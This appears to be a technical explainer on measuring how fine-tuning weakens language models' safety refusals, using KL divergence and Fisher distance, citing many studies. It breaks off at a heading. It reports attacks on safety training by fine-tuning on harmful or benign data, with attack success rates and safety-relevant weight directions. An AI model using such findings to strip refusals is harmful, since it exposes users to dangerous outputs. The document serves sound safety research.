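# Fisher distance as a measure of how far fine-tuning moves a model's safety behavior

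## What fine-tuning changes and how safety loss is measured

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a job such as answering medical questions or writing code. Developers normally train chat models beforehand to refuse harmful requests, and a model with that training is called aligned. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training even when the new examples contain nothing harmful, which researchers call benign fine-tuning.

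Fine-tuning damages safety much more in some runs than in others. If two copies of the same chat model are fine-tuned on different data, their parameters can move equally far from the original, yet one copy may still refuse harmful requests while the other answers them. The size of the move therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two. The Fisher distance may be a better measure because it weights each parameter change by its effect on the model's output. These weightings come from the Fisher matrix, which describes how fast the output changes for a small move in each direction.

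### Weights and the distance between two models

A language model is a fixed formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model that many of the early experiments used, has about seven billion. Written out in a fixed order, they are the coordinates of a single point in a space of seven billion dimensions, and training moves that point. If $\theta_0$ is the aligned original and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned model, the change $\Delta\theta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ is an arrow from one to the other. The raw parameter distance is the length of the arrow:

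$$\|\Delta\theta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{1,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Euclidean distance counts every weight equally, regardless of what the weight does in the model. A change of 0.001 in each of a million weights gives a distance of 1, and so does a change of 1 in a single weight.

Full fine-tuning lets the training procedure change all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside each one it adapts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write the result as

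$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank (the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$) and $\alpha$ a scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million entries, a rank of 8 leaves 65,536 numbers to train. Raw parameter distance applies to LoRA as well, since one can multiply out $BA$ and measure the change in $W$. LoRA caps the rank of that change but not its length, so a large $\alpha$ or a long run can still carry the model far.

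### Scoring the loss of safety

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives an unsafe answer. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, define it for $K$ harmful prompts $h_i$ as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S(f_\theta(h_i))$$

where $f_\theta(h_i)$ is the model's answer and $S$ equals 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise.

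The result then depends almost entirely on $S$. The simplest version checks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts an answer as unsafe if it contains none. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes the rate this way. Phrase matching can count nonsense as a successful attack, and fine-tuned models do sometimes produce nonsense. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned clinical model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. The model repeated one stock sentence about regulatory requirements, without helping or refusing.

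The more expensive version uses a second language model as a judge. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Their test set held 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They reported the average rating as the harmfulness score and the share of answers rated 5 as the harmfulness rate. If a model's answers go from a rating of 1 to a rating of 4, the score rises but the rate stays at zero.

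Other measures use the model's probabilities directly. Given a prompt $x$, a model defines a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all possible answers $y$. The refusal loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of one fixed refusal; Wang and colleagues use "I can't fulfill that request." The loss rises when that sentence becomes less likely, even if the model has only shifted toward a different refusal.

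The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions, $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose that a harmful prompt has only two possible answers, refuse and comply, and that the original model refuses with probability 0.99. Fine-tuned model A refuses with probability 0.98, and fine-tuned model B refuses with probability 0.60. Using natural logarithms, the divergence from the original to A is 0.003 and from the original to B is 0.459, although A and B could be the same raw parameter distance from the original. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping them raises B's figure to 1.175.

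A model produces real answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, often over hundreds of tokens. The divergence between two models over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers drawn from the first model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used this breakdown on Llama-2-7b-Chat while they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. The fine-tuned model diverged from the original mostly in the first few tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. The original model had opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful test prompts. The two-answer example is therefore more realistic than it looks, because much of the choice between refusing and complying happens in the opening words.

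These measures need not rise together. Many evaluations always use the model's most likely answer. Model B, which has a 60% chance of refusing, then refuses every time, so its attack success rate stays at 0 despite a divergence of 0.459. The result on that prompt flips to 1 once the refusal probability falls below one half. KL divergence can also rise without any loss of safety, as when a model replaces one wording of a refusal with another.

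Different safety measures can give different results for the same model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved copies of a model. As Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Dolly, a public set of general instructions with human-written answers, it fulfilled more harmful requests, but the toxicity of its answers to hate-speech prompts barely changed. For Mistral-7B, both rose. The choice of test prompts can matter just as much. One medical model tested by Seth and colleagues refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another standard collection.

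Measurements of safety loss are also noisy. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the Llama run with five random seeds, the share of harmful requests fulfilled after four passes through the data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of this spread comes from differences in the final weights, which a good distance measure might capture. The rest comes from random sampling of the answers, which no function of the weights can predict.

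### What harmless training data does to refusals

The first demonstrations date from 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, another public set of general instructions. The harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deliberately harmful data had a much larger effect, with five passes over ten examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%.

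The effect persists in newer models. Seth and colleagues gave four of them one pass of LoRA training on harmless data from up to five fields, then averaged the refusal rate over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in this average in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
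| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 checkpoints refused less than before fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes under maths may mean little, but a fall of 64.5 points is well outside the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues saw. After training on the same kind of data, one model lost most of its refusals and another lost almost none, so the field of the data is a poor guide to how far refusals will fall.

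Fine-tuning does not always cause this damage. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a third instruction set, and measured an attack success rate of 0.0%, compared with 15.96% after fine-tuning on Dolly. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and similar settings lowered the Dolly rate to 4.62%.

One common explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill because training on a new task overwrites the weights behind it. Qi and colleagues suggested this in 2023, along with a possible conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Fraser and colleagues tested the idea by having Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then training it on them. The training procedure was the same, but the answers contained little new to the model, and it lost far less safety than when trained on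 the human-written answers. This result is consistent with forgetting, but it doesn't separate the effect of new content from that of new format.

"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a few safety examples restore the lost refusals, so the knowledge behind them probably survives. The link to forgetting is still useful in practice because safety researchers can borrow remedies such as elastic weight consolidation, a training penalty that keeps important weights near their old values.

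### Equal distances, unequal damage

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that direction matters. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along straight lines in different directions, scaled to a common length, and tested the model at points along each line. Along random directions, its safety score on AdvBench stayed perfect for some distance and then collapsed. The score stayed perfect for a shorter distance along the direction that one pass of Alpaca training had moved the weights. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful data, while the scores for maths, coding and general knowledge held up. Along the most damaging direction they could find, the model lost every ability at the smallest step they tried.

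Weight changes of equal length can leave refusals intact or remove them. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around an aligned model where random weight changes don't affect safety, and described fine-tuning as moving the model out of that region.

Part of the basin's shape comes from the scoring. When Chen and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail scores with a score based on probabilities, the flat floor and steep walls became a smooth curve. They doubt that scoring fully explains the basin, since the model's wording often changed inside it while its answers stayed correct. Still, the scoring effect complicates the use of any distance that approximates KL divergence, because such a distance changes smoothly even where the attack success rate jumps.

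Raw parameter distance also has some value as a measure of safety loss. Kim and colleagues found that attack success rates tended to be higher in models whose weights had moved further. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.72% with LoRA and 15.96% with full fine-tuning, a difference they attribute to LoRA's smaller weight change. But LoRA also restricts which directions the weights can move in, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of direction.

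Even when a model moves in a direction known to be harmful, its safety does not fall in proportion to the distance. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far it moved towards a version they had trained to be harmful. Over the first six units of movement, its safety score from a separate reward model fell from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.0. A distance could therefore rank models correctly and still poorly predict how much safety each has lost.

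The first question is whether a distance that weights each parameter change by its effect on the model's output predicts the loss of refusals better than unweighted distance does. The second is whether training can keep that weighted distance small while the model still learns its new task.

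## Fisher distance as a measure of changed behavior

Calculating the KL divergence between two models requires running both. The Fisher distance estimates this divergence from the weight change, using how sensitive the original model's answers are to each weight.

### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Take a single prompt $x$. The KL divergence from the original model $\theta_0$ to the moved model $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$ is

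$$D(\Delta\theta) = \sum_y \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Only the last logarithm depends on the weight change. A Taylor expansion approximates it near $\theta_0$ from its value, slope and curvature there:

$$\log \pi_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(y \mid x) \approx \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) + g^\top \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta$$

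Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives how fast the log-probability of answer $y$ changes with each weight, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that log-probability. Both depend on the prompt and the answer.

When this expansion goes back into the divergence, the constant term cancels against the first logarithm. The linear term contains the average of $g$ over the model's own answers. That average is zero, because the probabilities of all the answers always add up to 1:

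$$\sum_y \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\, g = \sum_y \nabla \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A quicker argument is that the divergence is zero at $\theta_0$ and never negative, so $\theta_0$ is a minimum and the slope there is zero.

That leaves the curvature term, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top \mathbb{E}[H]\,\Delta\theta$. Differentiating the sum of the probabilities a second time shows that $\mathbb{E}[H] = -\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Averaging over prompts from a chosen set $\mathcal{D}$ then gives

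$$D(\Delta\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,g g^\top\big]$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ is an average of the outer product $gg^\top$, a table with $g_i g_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Each diagonal entry of $F$ is therefore the average squared effect of one weight on the log-probability of an answer. The off-diagonal entries show whether two weights tend to change the log-probability of the same answers in the same direction. For a model with seven billion weights, $F$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so anyone using it in practice has to approximate it.

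The Fisher distance is the length of the weight change as measured through this matrix:

$$d_F(\Delta\theta) = \sqrt{\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta}$$

Half the squared Fisher distance approximates the KL divergence between the two models. If the probabilities are smooth functions of the weights, the error shrinks with the cube of the size of the weight change. Halving a small change therefore cuts the estimate to a quarter and the error to about an eighth. Martens (2014) points out in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that swapping the two models in the divergence leaves the second-order term the same. So for small changes, their order makes almost no difference.

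Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested a version of the formula on 11 language models with between 125 million and 1.5 billion weights. Picozzi changed the models' activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) instead of their weights, and compared the predicted shift in the next-token distribution with the actual shift. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The changes were deliberately small. The result confirms that the formula works in real networks, but it doesn't establish how far fine-tuning can move the weights before the formula becomes inaccurate.

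### A model with two weights

Suppose that a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and can only refuse or comply with a harmful request. It refuses with probability $p = 0.9$. The logit of that probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is a constant plus $10a + 0.1b$, so the refusals depend a hundred times more strongly on $a$ than on $b$. For a model of this form the Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of the two coefficients:

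$$F = 0.09 \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0.09 \\ 0.09 & 0.0009 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares three changes to the weights.

| Change | Raw distance | Fisher distance | New refusal probability | Estimated KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower $a$ by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.768 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| Raise $a$ by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.961 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
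| Raise $b$ by 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.909 | 0.00045 | 0.00044 |

Raising $b$ by 1 moves the model ten times as far in parameter space as lowering $a$ by 0.1, but the estimated divergence is a hundred times smaller. Raw parameter distance would therefore rank the two changes in the wrong order. The estimate is about a quarter too low for the drop in $a$, and would be only 12% too low for a drop of 0.05.

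Fisher distance measures how much a model's behavior changes, but not whether the change is for the better. In the first two rows, lowering $a$ makes the model refuse less and raising $a$ makes it refuse more, yet both changes have a Fisher distance of 0.30.

### Which prompts, and which answers

Because $F$ is an average over prompts, the choice of prompts determines what the distance measures. Suppose the same two-weight model solves a mathematics problem with probability 0.9, and the logit for a correct solution is a constant plus $0.1a + 10b$. The Fisher matrix for mathematics then has 0.0009 in the entry for $a$ and 9 in the entry for $b$, the reverse of the matrix for harmful requests. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 gives an estimated divergence of 0.045 on the harmful request and 0.0000045 on the mathematics problem. Averaging the matrix over both prompts would give each weight an entry of about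 4.5, so the distance couldn't distinguish damage to safety from damage to mathematics.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate Fisher matrix for each skill. The safety Fisher is the matrix for harmful requests that the model should refuse. It depends on which requests are chosen, so a safety Fisher built from requests about weapons may miss a change in how the model handles requests about fraud.

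To connect changed answers with lost safety, Springer and colleagues score safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers:

$$u(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The safety loss is then $u(\theta_0) - u(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta)$. If the original model gives the ideal answers with exactly the ideal probabilities, an average over ideal answers is the same as an average over the model's own answers. The safety loss then equals the KL divergence, which the Fisher distance approximates.

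Without that assumption, the linear term is generally not zero, because the gradient $g$ averages to zero over the model's own answers but generally not over answers from another source. Suppose the two-weight model should always refuse but does so with probability 0.9. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 then produces a safety loss of $\log(0.9/0.768)$, or about 0.159. The linear term accounts for 0.1 of this and the Fisher term for only 0.045. Raising $a$ by 0.1 produces a safety loss of −0.065, an improvement, even though the Fisher distance is the same.

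Springer and colleagues also give a weaker condition under which their theorems still hold. It requires the safety loss to be at least as large as the Fisher estimate, up to an error that shrinks with the cube of the move's size. But the condition applies to small moves in every direction, so it still excludes any original model that a small step could make noticeably safer, including the two-weight model.

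The assumption seems reasonable for Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had little room to improve on Qi and colleagues' test prompts. But the linear term could be large for the newer models that Seth and colleagues tested, because they had much more room to improve even before fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by defining safety loss as the KL divergence from the aligned model itself, so they do not have to assume what an ideal answer is. However, this definition counts any departure from the aligned model as a loss, even one towards more refusals.

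### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The eigenvectors of $F$ are a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the answers are to movement along its direction. If $v_i$ are the eigenvectors, each of length 1, and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues, then

$$\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top \Delta\theta)^2$$

Each term is the squared distance moved along one direction, multiplied by the sensitivity $\lambda_i$ in that direction. If every $\lambda_i$ were 1, the sum would be the square of the raw parameter distance. Raw distance would therefore work just as well if the sensitivities were all similar.

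The eigenvalues of the two-weight model, 9.0009 and 0, aren't similar. The leading eigenvector points almost exactly along $a$. Moving along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 lowers $a$ by 0.01 for every increase of 1 in $b$, so the two effects on the logit cancel. Raising $b$ by 100 and lowering $a$ by 1 would move the weights a raw distance of about 100, but the model would still refuse with probability 0.9.

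If $F$ is singular, meaning it has at least one zero eigenvalue, two models with different weights can be at Fisher distance zero, so the Fisher distance isn't a distance between sets of weights in the strict mathematical sense. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, note that $F$ is normally singular in networks with more weights than they need. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to each diagonal entry of $F$. This adds $\epsilon\|\Delta\theta\|^2$ to the squared Fisher distance, which reintroduces a little of the raw distance.

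Zero sensitivity applies only to the prompts used to compute the matrix. Moving the weights in a direction that leaves every refusal unchanged may still ruin the model's mathematics. A zero eigenvalue also guarantees very little about long moves in a network whose outputs depend on the weights in a more complicated way than in the two-weight example.

The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, puts a limit on how much damage a given raw distance can do. Guo and colleagues write it as

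$$0 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

A short enough move is therefore safe in any direction, while a longer move could fall anywhere between the two limits. Springer and colleagues show that moving $n$ weights a distance $\eta$ in a random direction causes an average safety loss of about $\frac{\eta^2}{2n}$ times the sum of the eigenvalues. If a few directions out of seven billion account for most of that sum, a random move will have almost no component along them. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that safety survives longer moves in random directions than in the direction of Alpaca training, since a training direction can overlap more with the sensitive directions than a random one does.

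Guo and colleagues compared the eigenvalues for safety and for general knowledge in one model. They used 100 safety prompts with refusals as the target answers and 100 science questions with correct answers as the targets. For each weight matrix in each layer, they examined the 64 largest eigenvalues separately from those of other matrices. The largest eigenvalue accounted for an average of 49.1% of the total on the safety prompts, compared with 27.1% on the science questions. In one of the final layers, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. By another count, there were about 8 significant directions for safety and about 11 for science.

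Safety seems to depend on fewer directions, which is why researchers speak of safety-relevant directions, usually meaning the leading eigenvectors of the safety Fisher. But part of the difference may come from the target responses. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so their gradients probably do too, whereas answers to science questions have little in common.

The same researchers found that safety training had lowered the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. One possible reason is that when a model is nearly certain to refuse, a small change in its logit hardly alters the probability of refusal. In the two-weight model, the largest eigenvalue is roughly $100\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the refusal probability, so it falls from 9 at $p = 0.9$ to about 1 at 0.99 and 0.1 at 0.999.

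### Rescaling the weights

The units of a weight are arbitrary. Suppose that a programmer stores the number $A = 100a$ in place of $a$ and adjusts the formula to match, so that the refusal logit is a constant plus $0.1A + 0.1b$. The model gives exactly the same answers as before. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 now means lowering $A$ by 10, so the raw distance goes from 0.1 to 10. The gradient with respect to $A$ is 100 times smaller than the gradient with respect to $a$, so the diagonal entry of $F$ falls by a factor of 10,000, from 9 to 0.0009. The Fisher distance comes out the same in both versions:

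$$\sqrt{9 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{0.0009 \times 10^2} = 0.3$$

This works for any smooth and reversible change of coordinates. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the new weights with respect to the old ones, a small change $\Delta\theta$ becomes $J\Delta\theta$, the Fisher matrix becomes $J^{-\top}FJ^{-1}$, and the factors of $J$ cancel. Kristiadi and colleagues stress that any distance of this form would be invariant if people converted its matrix by the same rule. The Fisher matrix is more practical because recomputing it from the new gradients converts it automatically.

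Unlike the Fisher distance, the eigenvectors change when the weights are reparameterized. With $A$ in place of $a$, the leading eigenvector gives equal weight to $A$ and $b$, and its eigenvalue is 0.0018 instead of 9.0009. The Fisher distance of a particular change to the model therefore describes the model's behavior, but a list of safety-relevant directions depends partly on the choice of parameterization, and so do methods that block updates along those directions.

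*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways to change a network's weights without changing any output. In networks with the common ReLU activation, for instance, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out of it. In the standard attention layer of a language model, one can multiply the query and key matrices by a pair of matrices that cancel. Two models can therefore behave identically on every prompt and still be far apart in raw distance.

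These symmetries are a serious objection to raw distance in principle, but they probably aren't its main weakness in fine-tuning. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient has no component along a symmetry direction, because moving that way doesn't change the loss. It also reports that this component was $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$ in a small attention model, which is zero up to rounding error. Plain gradient descent therefore never steps directly along symmetry directions. Popular optimizers that rescale the step for each weight separately can, but the wide differences in sensitivity among the remaining directions are likely to matter more.

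### Why the Fisher matrix and not another

There are many other ways to weight changes in a probability distribution, but the Fisher weighting has a property that the others lack. Dowty (2017) explains this result, a theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov, in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*. Apart from a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric, or rule for measuring very small changes, that is invariant under sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that discards only details that can't help to tell one distribution in a family from another.

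For example, suppose a model has two wordings for a refusal and uses the shorter one in 30% of its refusals, whatever its weights are. The wording then adds no information about the weights beyond the fact that the model refused, so a metric that satisfies Chentsov's requirement gives a weight change the same length whether or not the record includes the wording.

The original theorem covers distributions over a finite number of outcomes and requires the metric to be defined for all such families and invariant under all of their sufficient statistics. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) adds that the metric must be continuous and that every outcome must have a probability above zero. Language models meet the conditions on outcomes if their answers have a maximum length, because the vocabulary is finite and the usual output layer gives every token some probability.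 Later versions of the theorem extend it to continuous data. According to Dowty, the two main extensions leave open whether an individual family of distributions might have another natural metric.

Chentsov's theorem is a good reason to prefer the Fisher matrix as a measure of statistical change, but it has no bearing on harm. Moving a tenth of the probability from one refusal to a differently worded refusal gives the same Fisher distance as moving it from a refusal to working instructions for a weapon, if the starting probabilities are the same. Computing $F$ from just two outcomes, refusal and compliance, would remove the effect of wording. The resulting distance can't be larger than the one for full answers, and it will be much smaller if most of the change was in the wording.

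### Distance along a path

The formula $\sqrt{\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta}$ uses the sensitivities at the original model for the entire move. The Fisher–Rao distance instead updates them along the way. It divides a path into tiny steps, measures each step with the Fisher matrix at that point, and adds up the lengths:

$$\text{length} = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\theta(t)^\top F(\theta(t))\,\dot\theta(t)}\;dt$$

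The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest such path. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, collect the cases in which an exact formula exists. For two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of refusal, it is

$$d_{FR} = 2\,\big|\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \arcsin\sqrt{q}\,\big|$$

and for any finite number of outcomes it is $2\arccos\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 in the two-weight model gives a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.362, compared with 0.300 from the local formula. The local formula falls short because the model becomes more sensitive as its refusal probability drops from 0.9 towards one half. For raising $b$ by 1, the two figures are 0.0294 and 0.0300.

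Miyamoto and colleagues point out that the Fisher–Rao distance, unlike KL divergence, is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Its maximum is $\pi$, which two distributions reach when they have no outcomes in common. For small changes, half its square approximately equals the KL divergence, as does half the square of the local distance.

Fisher length depends on the path. The exact formulas allow a path through any distribution, but a model can produce only some distributions, so the shortest path through weight space may be longer. The path that training follows may be longer still. A training run that moves away and then returns can have a large Fisher length even if the final model answers exactly as the original did.

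The local formula can differ from the Fisher length of a path when a change in weights is a symmetry of the network, meaning that it leaves the outputs unchanged. Let the refusal logit be a constant plus $u \times w$, with both weights equal to 1 and a refusal probability of 0.9. Doubling $u$ and halving $w$ leaves the product at 1, so the answers don't change, and a path that keeps the product at 1 throughout has a Fisher length of zero. The local formula assumes a straight line and constant slopes, so it predicts that the logit will rise by 0.5 and estimates a KL divergence of 0.011, when the true value is zero. The error almost disappears for a rescaling of 1%. Invariance to a change of units is exact, but the local formula is nearly invariant to a network's internal rescalings only when they are small.

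Anyone who has both models can avoid these approximations by estimating the KL divergence directly on harmful prompts. The local formula is still useful because, given one Fisher matrix for the original model, it can score a proposed weight change before anyone runs the changed model and attribute the predicted damage to particular directions. A training procedure can also use the formula to limit the next step, which is the idea behind the natural gradient.

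## Estimating the Fisher matrix of a large model

The full Fisher matrix of a model with seven billion weights has $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which would take roughly 200 million terabytes to store at 32 bits each. The diagonal alone takes 28 GB, which fits on one large GPU.

Scoring a single known weight change doesn't require the matrix at all. Because $F$ is an average of $gg^\top$,

$$\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top \Delta\theta)^2\big]$$

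Anyone who has both models can estimate the squared Fisher distance between them by computing the gradient for each of many prompts and answers, taking its dot product with the weight change, and averaging the squares. The only error in this estimate comes from sampling. Researchers need an approximation of the matrix itself to find the safety-relevant directions, or to constrain training before they know the final weights. An approximation also saves them from recomputing the gradients for every new fine-tuned model.

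### What each approximation drops

A diagonal estimate sets every entry of $F$ off the diagonal to zero. In the earlier two-weight model, raising $b$ by 100 and lowering $a$ by 1 leaves the refusals unchanged, so the squared Fisher distance is zero. The diagonal estimate gives $9 \times 1^2 + 0.0009 \times 100^2 = 18$, because it leaves out the off-diagonal terms that cancel this sum. If both weights rise by these amounts instead, the effects add up and the true value is 36, but the diagonal estimate is still 18.

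The error from using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can grow with the number of weights. If changes to $k$ weights each shift the refusal logit by the same amount in the same direction, the diagonal estimate of the squared distance is $k$ times too small. If the shifts have random signs, the estimate is right on average. The diagonal estimate is therefore least reliable for coordinated changes, which training is much more likely to produce than random noise is.

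Researchers usually estimate the diagonal of the Fisher matrix by averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand examples. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) instead used the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps during training, which takes less computation. It performed about as well in five applications. It is less attractive for a safety Fisher because it reflects the most recent training data rather than harmful requests in particular.

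A block estimate keeps the interactions between weights within one module (a single weight matrix in a single layer) and drops those between modules. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, so its block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or more than a petabyte. If the block is estimated from only 100 gradients, its nonzero eigenvalues can be found without building it, because they are the same as those of the 100-by-100 matrix of dot products between the gradients, divided by 100.

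The interactions between modules can be substantial. In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026) compressed pairs of module types in language models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Compressing some pairs together did more damage than compressing each module type alone did in total, especially when the pair included the attention layer's value matrix. Their approximation of the full Fisher matrix, which includes cross-layer terms, picked out the same pairs. However, on a network with 8,000 weights, small enough to check exactly, the best version of the approximation accounted for only 42.3% of the true second-derivative matrix. The size of the cross-layer terms in a large model is still uncertain.

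*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that moved weight matrices from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts. Adding more aligned MLP blocks (the feed-forward part of each layer) sometimes reduced refusals. A block-diagonal estimate adds up one nonnegative number per module, so it can't represent changes in different modules that offset each other. But these transplants were large changes, so the effect may come from higher-order terms that the full Fisher matrix would also miss.

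Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) compresses each block further. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors: the input $a$ to the module and the error signal $\delta$ at its output. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]$$

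The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. For the 4,096-by-4,096 module, the two factors have a total of 33.6 million entries.

K-FAC averages inputs and error signals separately, so it loses the link between them. Suppose a module has one output and two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Weapons requests activate only the first input, fraud requests activate only the second, and both are equally common. If the squared error signal is 1 for weapons and 0 for fraud, the true diagonal entries are 0.5 and 0, but K-FAC gives 0.25 for both. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, found that this loss can matter in practice. On the output layer of an image model, task similarities computed from separate averages were negatively correlated with the exact ones.

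The gradient over a whole answer is a sum of outer products, one per token, so the clean factorization no longer holds. *RSAVQ* (2025), a method for compressing language models, instead builds both factors from the gradient matrix $G$ of the whole sequence. For $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs, the factors are $\frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}[GG^\top]$ and $\frac{1}{m}\mathbb{E}[G^\top G]$. Their product has the right total sensitivity only if the average squared entry of $G$ is 1. Adding distances across modules therefore requires first dividing each module's product by that average.

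### Random projection

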